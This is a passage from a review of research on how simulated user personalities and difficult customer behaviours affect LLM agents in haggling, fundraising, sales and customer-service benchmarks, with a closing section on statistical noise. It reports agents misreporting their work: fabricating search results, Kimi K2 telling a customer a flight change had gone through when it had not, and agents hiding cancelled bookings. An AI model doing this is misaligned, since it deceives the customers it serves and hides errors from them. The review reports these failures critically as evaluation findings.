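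The instructions to the simulated users may explain this. They tell the donor to start with little willingness to give, and several of the listed ways to resist are polite. Asked to be both agreeable and resistant, GPT-3.5 may have produced people who stall politely and never agree to donate. The average number of turns in the donation task is consistent with this guess. If each failure counts as ten exchanges, agreeable users who promised a donation took about nine exchanges to do so, and open users took fewer than eight. The same calculation doesn't work for haggling, because some failed negotiations must have ended early or been counted differently. PPDPP failed with 69% of neurotic sellers, and at ten exchanges each, those failures alone would add 6.9 to the average, but the reported average is 6.81.

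In other simulations, agreeable characters are very easy to negotiate with. In *SOTOPIA-S4* (2025), an AI hiring manager negotiating salary and start date reached an agreement with 95% of the highly agreeable simulated candidates and none of the disagreeable ones. In the refund negotiations of *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026), agreeable characters eventually gave up more than 40% of the refund, while disagreeable and highly neurotic characters stayed below 10% for most of the conversation.

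Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of people and models in *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* They started from 248 conversations in which two people, playing the buyer and seller of a sports jersey bought online for a sick nephew, argued over a refund, bad reviews and an apology. They then had pairs of language models argue the same dispute, with personalities drawn from the range found among the human participants. Each side's score depended on how much it got of what it cared about.

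None of the Big Five traits predicted the people's scores. In all three models (GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Flash), more agreeable characters scored lower. This could be partly because the design made agreeable characters care more about the apology. The lack of a clear effect in 248 human conversations also doesn't rule one out. Still, the models seem to portray agreeableness as a readiness to lose, which is much cruder than how the people behaved.

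So PPDPP's trouble with agreeable users probably reflects how GPT-3.5 played them under those instructions. Neurotic users' stubbornness is harder to explain this way, because it appeared in more than one simulation. But there is little evidence of it in humans. Kwon and colleagues found that people high in neuroticism were less likely to accept an offer, but their partners were more likely to accept one, by almost the same amount. Only one side has to accept the other's offer for a dispute to end in agreement, so neurotic people may simply have had their offers accepted more often. No trait predicted whether people walked out.

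### METRO and the same 20 categories

*METRO* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the same two tasks and 20 persona categories, with 200 simulated users per task. The agents still ran on GPT-3.5, so the study provides little evidence about current models. But it included both the plain agent and PPDPP, which makes it a useful check on the earlier results.

The new agent, METRO, gets its tactics from transcripts of human conversations instead of a trained planner. A language model labels each move by the buyer or fundraiser and, after seeing the reply, turns the move into advice. For instance, when a seller is firm on the price, the buyer should offer something in return, such as picking up the item at once. METRO then sorts similar points in the conversations into 80 groups for haggling and 150 for fundraising. For each group, it builds a tree of the moves that followed and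 records how often they led to success.

To avoid relying on flukes, METRO scores each move partly by a cautious estimate of its success rate, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. This estimate is 0.34 for a move that worked in 2 of 2 attempts and 0.71 for one that worked in 80 of 100. During a conversation, METRO finds the tree that best matches the current situation and takes five pieces of advice for the next message and one longer sequence of moves from it. A language model then adapts these to the conversation.

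Success rates by trait were:

| Trait | Haggling: plain agent | Haggling: PPDPP | Haggling: METRO | Donation: plain agent | Donation: PPDPP | Donation: METRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Extraversion | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Openness | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
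| Neuroticism | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| All users | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Agreeable users were among the hardest for the agent in the 2024 study and the easiest in the 2026 study. With PPDPP as the agent in both, the success rate with agreeable donors was 0.18 in 2024 and 0.98 in 2026, while the rate with conscientious sellers fell from 0.69 to 0.10. In both studies, open and extraverted users were easier than neurotic ones in negotiation and persuasion, and donors with an analytical style were harder to persuade than those with a behavioral or conceptual style.

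The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the reversals. Zhang and colleagues generated their personas with GPT-4, whereas METRO used a language model to infer them from what real sellers and donors had written. Inferring personality from a negotiation can confuse it with circumstances, since a seller with plenty of room to cut the price will sound agreeable. If the simulated sellers kept the items and prices of the people they were based on, the agreeable ones also had easier tasks. Neither paper describes matching tasks across personalities. Yang and colleagues also stopped conversations after eight exchanges, not ten, and used a language model to judge the donor's final attitude instead of asking the donor after each exchange.

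How the researchers created the users and defined success mattered more than the choice of agent. The plain agent persuaded 9% of donors in the 2024 study and 62% in the 2026 one. That 53-point difference is larger than the best agent's lead over the plain one in either study. A success rate for "agreeable users" therefore means little without a description of both choices.

METRO seems to have narrowed the gap between personalities in haggling. Its success rates by trait ranged from 0.45 to 0.68, compared with 0.08 to 0.55 for PPDPP. This is less impressive given the prices it agreed to. METRO reached three times as many deals as the plain agent, but its average sale-to-list ratio overall was only slightly higher, at 0.19 against 0.15. In completed deals alone, the ratio was 0.33 for METRO and 0.83 for the plain agent, which for the road bike means paying about $238 rather than $166. METRO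 succeeded with neurotic sellers largely by conceding on price. Its ratio in completed deals with them was 0.20, or $256 for the bike.

In fundraising, the gap remained. METRO persuaded every extraverted donor but only 45% of neurotic ones. GDP-Zero, an agent that simulates possible continuations of the conversation before each message, persuaded 65% of neurotic donors. Yang and colleagues report this result, but it is an exception to their description of METRO as superior across all types of users.

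### A sales agent and Myers-Briggs types

*Exploring Personality-Aware Interactions in Salesperson Dialogue Agents* (Cheng, Chang and Chen, 2025) uses a different scheme, the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, which sorts people by four pairs of opposites: extraverted or introverted, sensing (interested in facts) or intuitive (interested in possibilities), thinking or feeling, and judging (fond of structure) or perceiving (flexible). Each person gets one label from each pair, which makes 16 types. The agent, SalesAgent, opens with small talk and tries to steer the conversation toward something it can sell or book, such as a restaurant table. Both the agent and the simulated users ran on Llama 2, a small model from 2023.

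SalesAgent succeeded in 42.1% of conversations overall. By label, the success rates were:

- intuitive 50%, sensing 44%
- perceiving 46%, judging 40%
- extraverted 42%, introverted 40.4%
- thinking 38%, feeling 36%

The overall rate is below the 44% to 50% range for sensing and intuitive users because each simulated user has only one label. In the 16-type scheme, everyone is either sensing or intuitive, but here those users account for only a quarter of the conversations, and the others pull the average down. Cheng and colleagues wrote ten personas for each of the eight labels and ran five conversations with each persona, 400 in all. An extraverted user in this study is neither thinking nor feeling, so the results don't describe any of the 16 types.

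Intuitive users' six-point lead over sensing users amounts to about three conversations, since each label has only about 50. Cheng and colleagues report no significant difference in success between any pair of opposing labels. Their clearest result is that the agent chose to stay on the current topic more often with perceiving users than with judging ones (40% against 31%, p = 0.013). They take this as a sign of the users' engagement, but it measures the agent's decisions.

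Some of the paper's claims also don't match its results. The introduction reports success rates of 82.7% for extraverted users and 62.1% for judging users, but these figures are GPT-4's ratings of how natural the conversations were. According to the discussion, feeling users had higher success, but their success rate was the lowest of the eight groups.

The personas also differ in age and occupation, which may matter as much as the label. In *From Simulation to Strategy* (2025), the same sales agent had over 9,000 conversations with simulated users who varied in age, gender and occupation. It succeeded with 61% of adults and 46% of teenagers, and the differences between age groups were significant (p = 0.02). The 15-point gap between adults and teenagers is larger than any between two opposite Myers-Briggs labels. With only ten personas per label, a few more young users under one label than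 under its opposite could produce a difference of several points unrelated to personality.

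## Customer service: impatient, digressive and vague users

In customer service, unlike in haggling, the agent and the user want the same outcome. Customers who ramble or lose their temper still want their train tickets. If the agent gets them tickets less often than it does for polite customers, it is giving them worse service.

Shim and colleagues explain in the most detail how this happens. Their simulated users make impossible requests, digress, lose patience or send incomplete messages, but a tracker makes sure they eventually supply all the facts of the task.

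### Five agents and four kinds of difficult customer

Shim and colleagues tested five agents from 2024 and 2025 on 157 of the τ-bench tasks and on 89 tasks from MultiWOZ, a dataset of conversations about planning a trip to Cambridge. In each of these MultiWOZ tasks, the customer wants several bookings, such as a restaurant table and a train. Scoring follows τ-bench, as does the limit of 30 steps, in which messages to the customer also count. Every agent attempted every task four times with each kind of customer, and the success rates (in percent) were:

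| Agent | Tasks | Cooperative | Impossible requests | Digressing | Impatient | Incomplete messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | MultiWOZ | 92.7 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 90.7 | 88.2 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | MultiWOZ | 23.6 | 16.9 | 9.8 | 26.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3-235b | MultiWOZ | 77.8 | 62.4 | 57.3 | 69.4 | 69.9 |
| Qwen3-30b | MultiWOZ | 48.3 | 47.2 | 27.2 | 41.0 | 26.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | MultiWOZ | 62.6 | 54.8 | 49.4 | 47.5 | 48.6 |
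| GPT-4.1-mini | τ-bench | 45.5 | 41.7 | 39.5 | 45.1 | 45.4 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | τ-bench | 12.0 | 10.0 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-235b | τ-bench | 41.4 | 36.8 | 32.3 | 37.6 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-30b | τ-bench | 27.9 | 26.6 | 20.4 | 24.8 | 30.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | τ-bench | 21.8 | 18.5 | 14.7 | 17.8 | 16.4 |

Digression lowered success the most, by an average of 29.1% across the ten rows, compared with 17.7% for incomplete messages, 12.3% for impossible requests and 10.6% for impatience. These are relative drops, so a fall from 50% to 40% counts as 20%. In percentage points, digression lowered success by 10.7 on average. The relative figure is so large partly because the average gives weak and strong agents equal weight. GPT-4.1-nano, for example, lost only five points to digression on τ-bench, but that was 43% of its successes.

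Some agents were much more robust than others. On MultiWOZ, GPT-4.1-mini's score fell from 92.7% with cooperative customers to 89.3% with digressing ones, while Qwen3-235b's fell from 77.8% to 57.3%. The gap between the two agents grew from 15 points to 32, so a company that tested them only on cooperative customers would underestimate the difference. Larger models weren't always more robust. When customers made impossible requests on MultiWOZ, Qwen3-235b lost 15 points and the much smaller Qwen3-30b lost only one.

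### How the conversations go wrong

A digressing customer might ask for travel tips while booking a train. The agent has to respond and then return to the booking, and the customer complains if it ignores the question. Agents often failed to complete the main task. On MultiWOZ, Qwen3-235b failed to make 189 bookings, up from 59, while GPT-4.1-mini failed to make only 7, up from 6. But on τ-bench, GPT-4.1-mini left out a required database change in 243 cases, up from 176.

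GPT-4.1-nano received the most complaints. It ran out of steps and failed in 44% of its MultiWOZ conversations with digressing customers, compared with 15% with cooperative ones. When Shim and colleagues raised the limit to 50 steps for GPT-4.1-nano and Qwen3-30b, the gap between cooperative and digressing customers shrank by only about a third.

When a customer wants something impossible, the agent should decline and carry on. On MultiWOZ, agents have to look up a tool's documentation before using it, and some looked up the same pages repeatedly. GPT-4.1-mini's repeated look-ups rose from 0.02 to 0.57 per conversation. Shim and colleagues see repeated look-ups as a primary cause of the lower success rates, because each one uses a step. GPT-4.1-nano's results fit this explanation, since it ran out of steps more often. But GPT-4.1-mini's success rate fell by only three points despite its extra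 look-ups, so they can't be very damaging in themselves.

Qwen3-235b seldom repeated a look-up. Instead, it made up results for searches it had not run. It did this 0.33 times per conversation with cooperative customers, 1.13 times with those who made impossible requests, and 1.01 times with those who digressed. The high rate with digressing customers may help explain why Qwen3-235b did so badly with them.

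Incomplete messages led agents to fill in fields that their tools, such as a booking tool, don't have. Qwen3-30b did this 6.4 times per conversation on MultiWOZ, up from 4.8, and its success rate almost halved. On τ-bench, where the agent's prompt contains the documentation for every tool, the model hardly ever invented fields and its success rate didn't fall. Shim and colleagues suspect that the documentation explains the difference. If they are right, developers could avoid much of this problem by including it in the prompt.

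Impatient customers made all five agents apologize more. Apologies went from 3% to 25% of Qwen3-30b's messages on MultiWOZ. According to Shim and colleagues, apologizing uses up steps, and the delay annoys the customer further. The evidence for this is weak:

- GPT-4.1-nano apologized the most on MultiWOZ, in 36% of its messages, yet it did slightly better with impatient customers than with cooperative ones.
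- Qwen3-30b succeeded with 41% of impatient customers whether it had 30 steps or 50.

Causation may also run the other way. These customers lose patience only when the agent is slow or reports a failure, so an agent that is already struggling has more reasons to apologize.

Impatience also led agents to transfer customers to human colleagues more often, which these success rates don't capture. The original τ-bench allows such transfers. In an earlier experiment with 240 conversations per kind of customer, GPT-4.1-mini transferred 17 cooperative customers and 87 impatient ones. Transfers by GLM-4.5 rose from 16 to 54, and those by DeepSeek-V3.1 from 27 to 75. Because agents used the option so often, Shim and colleagues removed it from their main test, along with the eight tasks in which a transfer was the right solution. The small effect of impatience in the table therefore applies to agents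 that can't transfer customers. Where agents can, an impatient customer may be several times as likely to have to wait for a human.

### Two difficulties at once

GPT-4.1-mini was fairly robust to each difficult customer behavior alone, but not to combinations of them. On τ-bench, it succeeded with 45.5% of cooperative customers, 45.1% of impatient ones and 45.4% of those who sent incomplete messages, but with only 38.1% of customers who were impatient and also sent incomplete messages. On MultiWOZ, its success rate was at least 88% with each behavior alone and between 76% and 86% with each pair.

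Shim and colleagues tested six pairs of behaviors on both sets of tasks. In ten of the twelve cases, the pair lowered the agent's performance by more than the sum of the two behaviors' separate effects. The exceptions were the two cases that combined digression with impossible requests. One plausible reason for the larger drops is that one difficulty can make another worse. For instance, an incomplete message forces the agent to ask another question, and the delay can anger an impatient customer.

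The most damaging pairs were digression with incomplete messages on MultiWOZ (76.1%) and digression with impatience on τ-bench (33.8%), but both are probably rare in practice. As Shim and colleagues point out, people in a hurry don't usually make small talk. Impatience with incomplete messages is more realistic, since an angry person might type to a chatbot that way.

### Customers who hold back information

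Because of the tracker, even the angriest customer in Shim and colleagues' test tells the agent everything it needs. He, Kumar and colleagues have no such safeguard in τ-Trait, their extension of τ-bench. They use their steering method, TraitBasis, to add one of four traits. They also add telecom and telehealth tasks. The table shows how much each agent's success changed, in percent, compared with the same simulated user without the trait:

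| Tasks | Agent | Skepticism | Confusion | Impatience | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GLM-4.5 | −11.0 | −16.9 | −12.8 | −12.2 |
| Airline | GPT-4o | −6.7 | −5.0 | −4.4 | −6.7 |
| Airline | Kimi K2 | −11.8 | −9.5 | −6.2 | −7.1 |
| Airline | GPT-5 | −22.5 | −19.2 | −22.5 | −17.5 |
| Retail | GLM-4.5 | +0.2 | −5.4 | −2.6 | −0.5 |
| Retail | GPT-4o | −29.2 | −34.2 | −25.9 | −22.9 |
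| Retail | Kimi K2 | −21.9 | −45.7 | −31.2 | −21.4 |
| Retail | GPT-5 | −23.3 | −44.1 | −62.6 | −28.3 |
| Telecom and telehealth | GLM-4.5 | +0.8 | −16.8 | −3.9 | −2.3 |
| Telecom and telehealth | GPT-4o | −11.5 | −14.0 | −16.9 | −8.7 |
| Telecom and telehealth | Kimi K2 | −11.4 | −18.1 | −14.7 | −4.5 |
| Telecom and telehealth | GPT-5 | −24.5 | −30.0 | −11.5 | −13.5 |

The paper's abstract gives average drops of 4% to 20%, and its introduction gives a worst case of 46%, for Kimi K2 with confused retail customers. These figures seem to leave out GPT-5, which dropped 27% on average and 63% with impatient retail customers. GPT-5 was the newest of the four agents, so newer models aren't necessarily more robust.

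Averaged over all twelve rows, performance fell by 22% with confused users, 18% with impatient users, 14% with skeptical users and 12% with incoherent users. Three of the agents lost the most on retail tasks, but GLM-4.5 was barely affected there and lost the most on airline tasks. The telecom and telehealth rows are the least reliable because they rest on only 38 tasks by the count in *CAST*, compared with 120 for retail and 60 for airline.

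These figures are probably relative drops, since He, Kumar and colleagues label them "percentage delta" and describe them as relative to τ-bench. GPT-4o solved 55% of retail tasks with the ordinary simulated user, so a 34% drop with confused customers would leave 36% if it is relative, but only 21% if it is in percentage points. Some doubt remains because GPT-4o's airline figures are also exactly what percentage-point changes would look like over 60 tasks run three times.

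He, Kumar and colleagues also reworded 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether a model makes the right tool calls, so that each request showed one of the four traits. Scores fell by 41 to 68% for GPT-4o and 48 to 80% for Kimi K2, and skepticism and confusion caused the largest drops. These percentages must be relative to the original scores, because 200 tasks run three times cannot produce a change of, for example, 64.41 percentage points.

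In one pair of conversations, Omar Davis wants to downgrade all his business-class flights to economy and find out how much he saves. With the ordinary simulated user, Kimi K2 lists his five business-class reservations, gets his approval and starts changing them. The skeptical version of Omar asks why he should bother giving all these details. He provides his user ID but objects to giving the reservation numbers. Kimi K2 could probably have found the reservations from the user ID, but it submits a change to just one of them, with the cabin still set to business class. It then tells him that the change to economy has gone through and that he has saved $6,594, and he leaves.

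He, Kumar and colleagues blame the agent's lack of persistence, since Omar would have given the information if it had kept asking. But Kimi K2 also reported a change it hadn't made, which is more serious because Omar has no reason to complain until he sees his booking.

Impatience may do more harm here than in Shim and colleagues' test because the simulated customer holds back information. This also makes the drops harder to interpret, because the customer is a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and steering might make it forget or garble a fact that any agent would need. Some of the failures may come from the simulated user rather than the agent.

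### Anger, impatience and vagueness compared

An angry customer is often impatient and unclear as well. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *ECom-Bench*, separated the three. Their benchmark draws on real conversations with an online seller's customer service, mostly about furniture and home appliances. They tested every combination of calm or angry, patient or impatient, and clear or vague. GPT-4o was the agent, and another model, Qwen-Max, played the customer. The results in percent were:

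| Emotion | Patience | Style | pass^1 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | High | Clear | 58.3 | 30 |
| Angry | High | Clear | 55.0 | 30 |
| Calm | Low | Clear | 48.1 | 20 |
| Angry | Low | Clear | 46.6 | 25 |
| Calm | High | Vague | 45.0 | 20 |
| Angry | High | Vague | 45.0 | 30 |
| Calm | Low | Vague | 45.0 | 20 |
| Angry | Low | Vague | 40.0 | 10 |

Pass^1 falls from 58.3% with the easiest customer to 40% with the hardest, and pass^3 falls from 30% to 10%. Vagueness lowers pass^1 by about eight points, impatience by six and anger by only two or three, each averaged over the other two characteristics. An angry customer who explains the problem clearly and stays to answer questions is almost as easy to serve as a calm one.

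The test used only 20 tasks, however, so each task is worth five points and the fall in pass^3 amounts to about four tasks. Wang, Peng and colleagues also chose tasks where they expected the persona to matter, so the effect across all 53 tasks in the benchmark would presumably be smaller.

The paper explains each of the three effects differently. Vague customers don't know the technical terms that the agent needs for its tools. Impatient customers leave before they have answered all its questions. Angry customers can lead the agent to make up an answer without checking with a tool. The paper doesn't report how often each of these happened, but vagueness and impatience would both leave the agent short of information, which fits their having larger effects than anger.

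An impatient customer can also make the agent stop asking questions too soon. *HoosierHelp* (2026), which tests agents that help people find social services in Indiana, gives an example with GPT-4.1-mini. A user who needs housing in the town of Brazil, Indiana, tells the agent to hurry up because he has no time for all these questions. The agent then searches for Monday at noon in a county he never mentioned, and recommends the wrong service. It could have searched with the information it had and left the optional fields empty.

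Vagueness is a fair test only if the agent can get the missing information by asking. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) meets this condition with a customer who gives only part of his identification at first and the rest when the agent asks. If the agent fails with him, it either didn't ask or didn't wait for the answer. The paper also describes a customer who insists on going one small step at a time and wants each step confirmed. Such a customer could use up an agent's step limit without being rude or unclear.

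### Newer agents

Agents have become much better with ordinary simulated users. In tests by He, Kumar and colleagues, GPT-4o solved 35% of τ-bench's airline tasks when GPT-4o also played the customer. GPT-5.5 solves 79.5% of a corrected version of these tasks, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

Difficult customers still caused problems for agents in the first half of 2026. Wang, Sivaraman and Li (2026), in *CRAB-Bench*, had four agents book trips consisting of two flights, a hotel and an attraction that had to fit together, for example within a budget. One simulated user was the usual cooperative kind. The other was more realistic: it kept its replies short, gave most details only when asked and corrected the agent's mistakes without helping it recover. It was also terse, neutral or impatient. The success rates were:

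| Agent | Cooperative user | Realistic user | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 32% | 38% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 44% | 31% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 45% | 20% | 57% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 75% | 61% | 19% |

The success rate was no lower with impatient users than with the other two personas. Wang, Sivaraman and Li suggest that impatient users' irritation can even help, because a customer who angrily points out an error tells the agent what to fix. Shim and colleagues similarly found that impatience does little harm as long as the customer provides the facts.

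Terse users made the agents less efficient. The agents repeated more tool calls, and GLM-5 canceled about twice as many bookings because it had made them before it had enough information. Wang, Sivaraman and Li conclude that withholding information is the most damaging behavior overall. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, they report that a short, blunt message style did the most damage, cutting the success rate from 48% to 20%. The effects of style and withheld information are hard to separate, since short messages usually contain less information.

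All four agents also admitted fewer mistakes to the realistic user, although they canceled more bookings. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of admitted errors fell from 2.7% to 0.3%. Shim and colleagues' older agents, by contrast, apologized too much. Silent correction seems worse for the customer, who may not find out that the agent booked the wrong hotel and then canceled it.

The most recent results come from *τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026), which has 580 tasks in ten areas, from airlines to banking. The simulated users have emotions such as annoyance, dread or relief, and vary in politeness, urgency and trust. A user who gets fed up with unnecessary questions can end the conversation, which then counts as a failure. The agents tested include several from late 2026, though not the strongest commercial models.

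With GLM-5.2 playing the customer, the best agent was GLM-5.3, which succeeded in 78.6% of its attempts and completed 66.5% of tasks in all three attempts. Singh and colleagues' headline results don't include a neutral user, so they don't show how much of the difficulty comes from emotion. The tasks are also longer than those in τ-bench, requiring an average of 6.5 tool calls instead of 3.

The results depended heavily on which model played the customer. When Qwen3-235B took over the role, the best agent was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with an average success rate of 55.9%. The share of tasks that GLM-5.3 completed in all three attempts fell from 66.5% to 31.7%. Perhaps Qwen3-235B's customers gave up sooner or explained themselves less clearly. GLM-5.3 may also have worked better with customers played by its predecessor.

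## How to tell a real difference between user types from noise

An agent that serves every type of user equally well will still show a different success rate for each type, because each rate comes from a limited number of conversations. Readers need to know whether the gaps are larger than chance alone would produce. How large a gap chance can produce depends mostly on the number of conversations and separate tasks behind each rate, and papers often leave readers to work this out.

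### The standard error of a success rate

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured success rate and the rate the same agent would reach over an endless series of such conversations. For a rate p measured in n independent conversations, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95% of measured rates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. The standard error of the difference between two independent rates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

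The haggling test by Zhang and colleagues used 300 simulated sellers, 60 for each of five personality traits. PPDPP, the agent with a trained planner, reached a deal with 76% of open sellers and 31% of neurotic ones, a gap of 45 points. The standard errors are 5.5 and 6.0 points for the two rates and 8.1 points for the gap. The gap is more than five times its standard error, so chance can't plausibly explain it. Its size is still uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 29 to 61 points.

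In the same table, PPDPP does worse than the plain agent with neurotic sellers, at 31% against 33%. The difference amounts to roughly one seller in 60, and its standard error is 8.5 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a 19-point loss to a 15-point gain. Zhang and colleagues count this among the cases in which PPDPP performs worse, but it shows only that the planner brought no clear benefit with these sellers.

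These calculations assume one conversation per user. That fits the donation task, where the overall success rates are multiples of 1/300 (PPDPP's 32.33% is 97 donors out of 300). But most of the overall haggling rates are multiples of 1/900. The plain agent's 44.44% is 400 out of 900 but isn't a whole number out of 300, so each seller may have negotiated three times. If those repeats were fully independent, the 45-point gap would be nearly ten standard errors and the two-point loss less than half of one. Repeated conversations with the same seller probably tend to end alike, so the correct figures lie between these and the ones that assume one conversation per seller, and neither conclusion changes.

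An estimate of how much a gap changed is less certain than an estimate of either gap. PPDPP's planner apparently widened the difference between open and neurotic sellers from 20 points to 45. This 25-point change combines four measured rates and has a standard error of about 12 points, so it is only about two standard errors from zero. The evidence that the gap exists is much stronger than the evidence that the planner widened it.

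Detecting small differences between user types requires many users. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the usual 5% significance threshold, the standard error of the difference must be at most 1/2.8 of that gap. When success rates are near 50%, a test needs about 390 users in each category to detect a ten-point gap and about 1,570 to detect a five-point gap. Zhang and colleagues have 15 users in each of their 20 combinations of trait and decision-making style, so a success rate near 50% in any one combination has a 95% confidence interval of about ±25 points.

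The formula also fails when the success rate is at or near 0% or 100%. METRO, the agent that learns tactics from transcripts, persuaded all 40 extraverted donors in the test by Yang and colleagues. For this result, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if another 40 donors were certain to agree. The Wilson interval, which METRO uses to judge its tactics, gives a more plausible range of 91% to 100%.

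### Matched tasks and small counts

When users from two persona categories bring the same tasks, a task that the agent solves for both or for neither doesn't contribute to the gap in success rates. Only the tasks with different outcomes do, and there may be few of them.

Deng and colleagues had GPT-5.5 tutor simulated students on 29 mathematical proofs. It succeeded on 25 proofs (86.21%) when the student liked to learn from examples and on 20 (68.97%) when the student was concise and independent. The 17.24-point gap is a difference of only five proofs.

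In the most favorable case, five proofs succeeded only with the first student and none only with the second. If the persona made no difference, each of these five would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The chance that all five go the same way is

$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = 0.0625$$

which just misses the usual 5% threshold. The evidence could also be much weaker. GPT-5.5 failed on four proofs with the first student and nine with the second. If these were 13 different proofs, the split would be nine to four, and the same test would give p = 0.27. The paper doesn't report the split, but the totals set limits on it. The table applies this test to four of the gaps that Deng and colleagues highlight.

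| Agent and domain | Tasks | Successes with each persona | Most favorable split | p | Least favorable split | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, proofs | 29 | 29 and 27 | 2–0 | 0.50 | 2–0 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.5, proofs | 29 | 25 and 20 | 5–0 | 0.06 | 9–4 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, coding | 100 | 93 and 76 | 17–0 | 0.00002 | 24–7 | 0.003 |
| GPT-6 Astra, customer service | 132 | 125 and 95 | 30–0 | 0.000000002 | 37–7 | 0.000005 |

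The gaps for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek are almost the same size in percentage points, but DeepSeek's is based on 17 tasks and GPT-5.5's on five. Astra's customer-service gap between customers who doubt themselves and those who ask for reasons is convincing regardless of the split.

Small counts can also make it hard to tell whether an attempt to close the gaps between user types had an effect. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a web browser for the user. Each of the 74 tasks came once in its original wording and four times in the words of a persona, such as an older adult or a practical user with a deadline. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to ask the user a question before acting. On the 36 tasks that change something on a website, the number it completed with the original wording fell from 21 (0.583) to 17 (0.472). Li and colleagues conclude that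 the extra question lowers completion, because the simulated user answered with constraints that weren't in the instruction. They may well be right, but a drop of four tasks could also be chance. Even if only four tasks changed outcome, all from success to failure, a two-sided sign test would give p = 0.125.

With more tasks, matching makes a test much more sensitive. In another experiment, Li and colleagues gave Astra the user's profile and reran the same persona requests. Across 144 runs with the profile and 144 without, completion of the website tasks rose by 2.8 points, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to 6.9. That interval is about ±4 points, but it would have been about ±11 if the two sets of runs had been unrelated. The same request on the same site usually ends the same way twice, so little random variation remains in the difference.

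The general method is to calculate a difference d for each task, then treat the differences as the data:

$$SE = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of tasks. If the agent attempts each task several times with each persona, d is the difference between the agent's success rates with the two personas on that task. For small counts the coin-toss test is safer. With a five-to-zero split on 29 proofs, for example, this formula gives a gap of 2.4 standard errors, which looks more convincing than the exact p of 0.06.

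### Many conversations but few tasks

Repeating a task provides different information from adding a new one. Shim and colleagues, who tested agents with difficult customers, ran each of their 89 travel-booking tasks four times. The 356 conversations with each kind of customer give a good estimate of the agent's success on those 89 tasks, but a less reliable estimate of its success on other bookings, because an unusual task counts four times.

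If each task or persona supplies m conversations, and the results within such a cluster have a correlation of ρ, the n conversations are worth only

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. In the sales test by Cheng and colleagues, each Myers-Briggs label had ten personas with five conversations each. If the correlation were 0.2, those 50 conversations would carry as much information as 28 independent ones.

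In a finance test by Deng and colleagues, some simulated clients challenged the assistant's advice, either by asking to see its reasoning or by disagreeing on instinct. Assistants lost 14.9% of the points they had already earned for their recommendation with these clients, compared with 5.9% with four other kinds of client. A standard significance test that treats each point on the scoring sheet as independent gives p < 10⁻³⁰ for this difference. But the points are not independent, because they all come from 69 questions and an assistant that withdraws its recommendation can lose several at once.

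Deng and colleagues therefore also use a bootstrap. They draw 69 questions at random from the original 69, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculate the difference. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval, which here runs from 6.3 to 12.4 points around a difference of 9.0. This implies a standard error of about 1.6 points. The first test implies a standard error below 0.8, which overstates the information in the data at least fourfold. The 9.0-point difference is still convincing, at nearly six bootstrap standard errors, but a difference of three standard errors on the first test would be only one and a half on the bootstrap, which is too few to be convincing.

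Adding more agents has a similar limit. In a medical test by Deng and colleagues, all 20 assistants asked more of the relevant questions with an informed, forthcoming patient than with a private, hurried one. Twenty fair coin tosses would all land the same way about once in 500,000 attempts. But the assistants' results aren't independent like coin tosses, because all 20 faced the same 200 cases, and mostly the same model played the patient. Their agreement shows that the pattern isn't peculiar to one assistant, but it might not appear with another patient simulator.

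For each conversation, Zhang and colleagues sampled ten judgments of whether the agent had succeeded. Repeated scoring makes the verdict more stable but adds no users, so the standard errors for 60 users per trait still apply.

### Picking the best and worst of many

Readers naturally compare the highest and lowest rows of a table. The gap between those rows grows with the number of categories, even if the agent treats everyone the same, because more categories give more chances for a result that is unusually high or low by chance. Splitting a fixed number of users into more categories widens the gap further, because each rate is then based on fewer conversations.

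Suppose an agent succeeds with 58% of users of every kind. On average, chance alone would produce the following gaps between its best and worst categories:

| Number of categories | 300 users in total | 60 users in each category |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 points | 7 points |
| 5 | 15 points | 15 points |
| 20 | 48 points | 24 points |

With 300 users in 20 categories, the observed success rate in the worst category would typically be 34%, even if the agent served all users equally well. Comparing the worst categories of two studies is therefore fair only if the studies have similar numbers of categories and users.

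The same problem affects GPT-5.5's gap of 17.24 points, or five proofs, which Deng and colleagues selected for its size. Twenty assistants and six student personas make 300 comparisons, minus some with missing grades, so a few gaps this large are unsurprising. Averaged over all 20 assistants, the six personas differ by only 2.81 points on these proofs. A new run of the GPT-5.5 comparison would probably give a smaller gap, because a gap selected for its size is partly due to luck.

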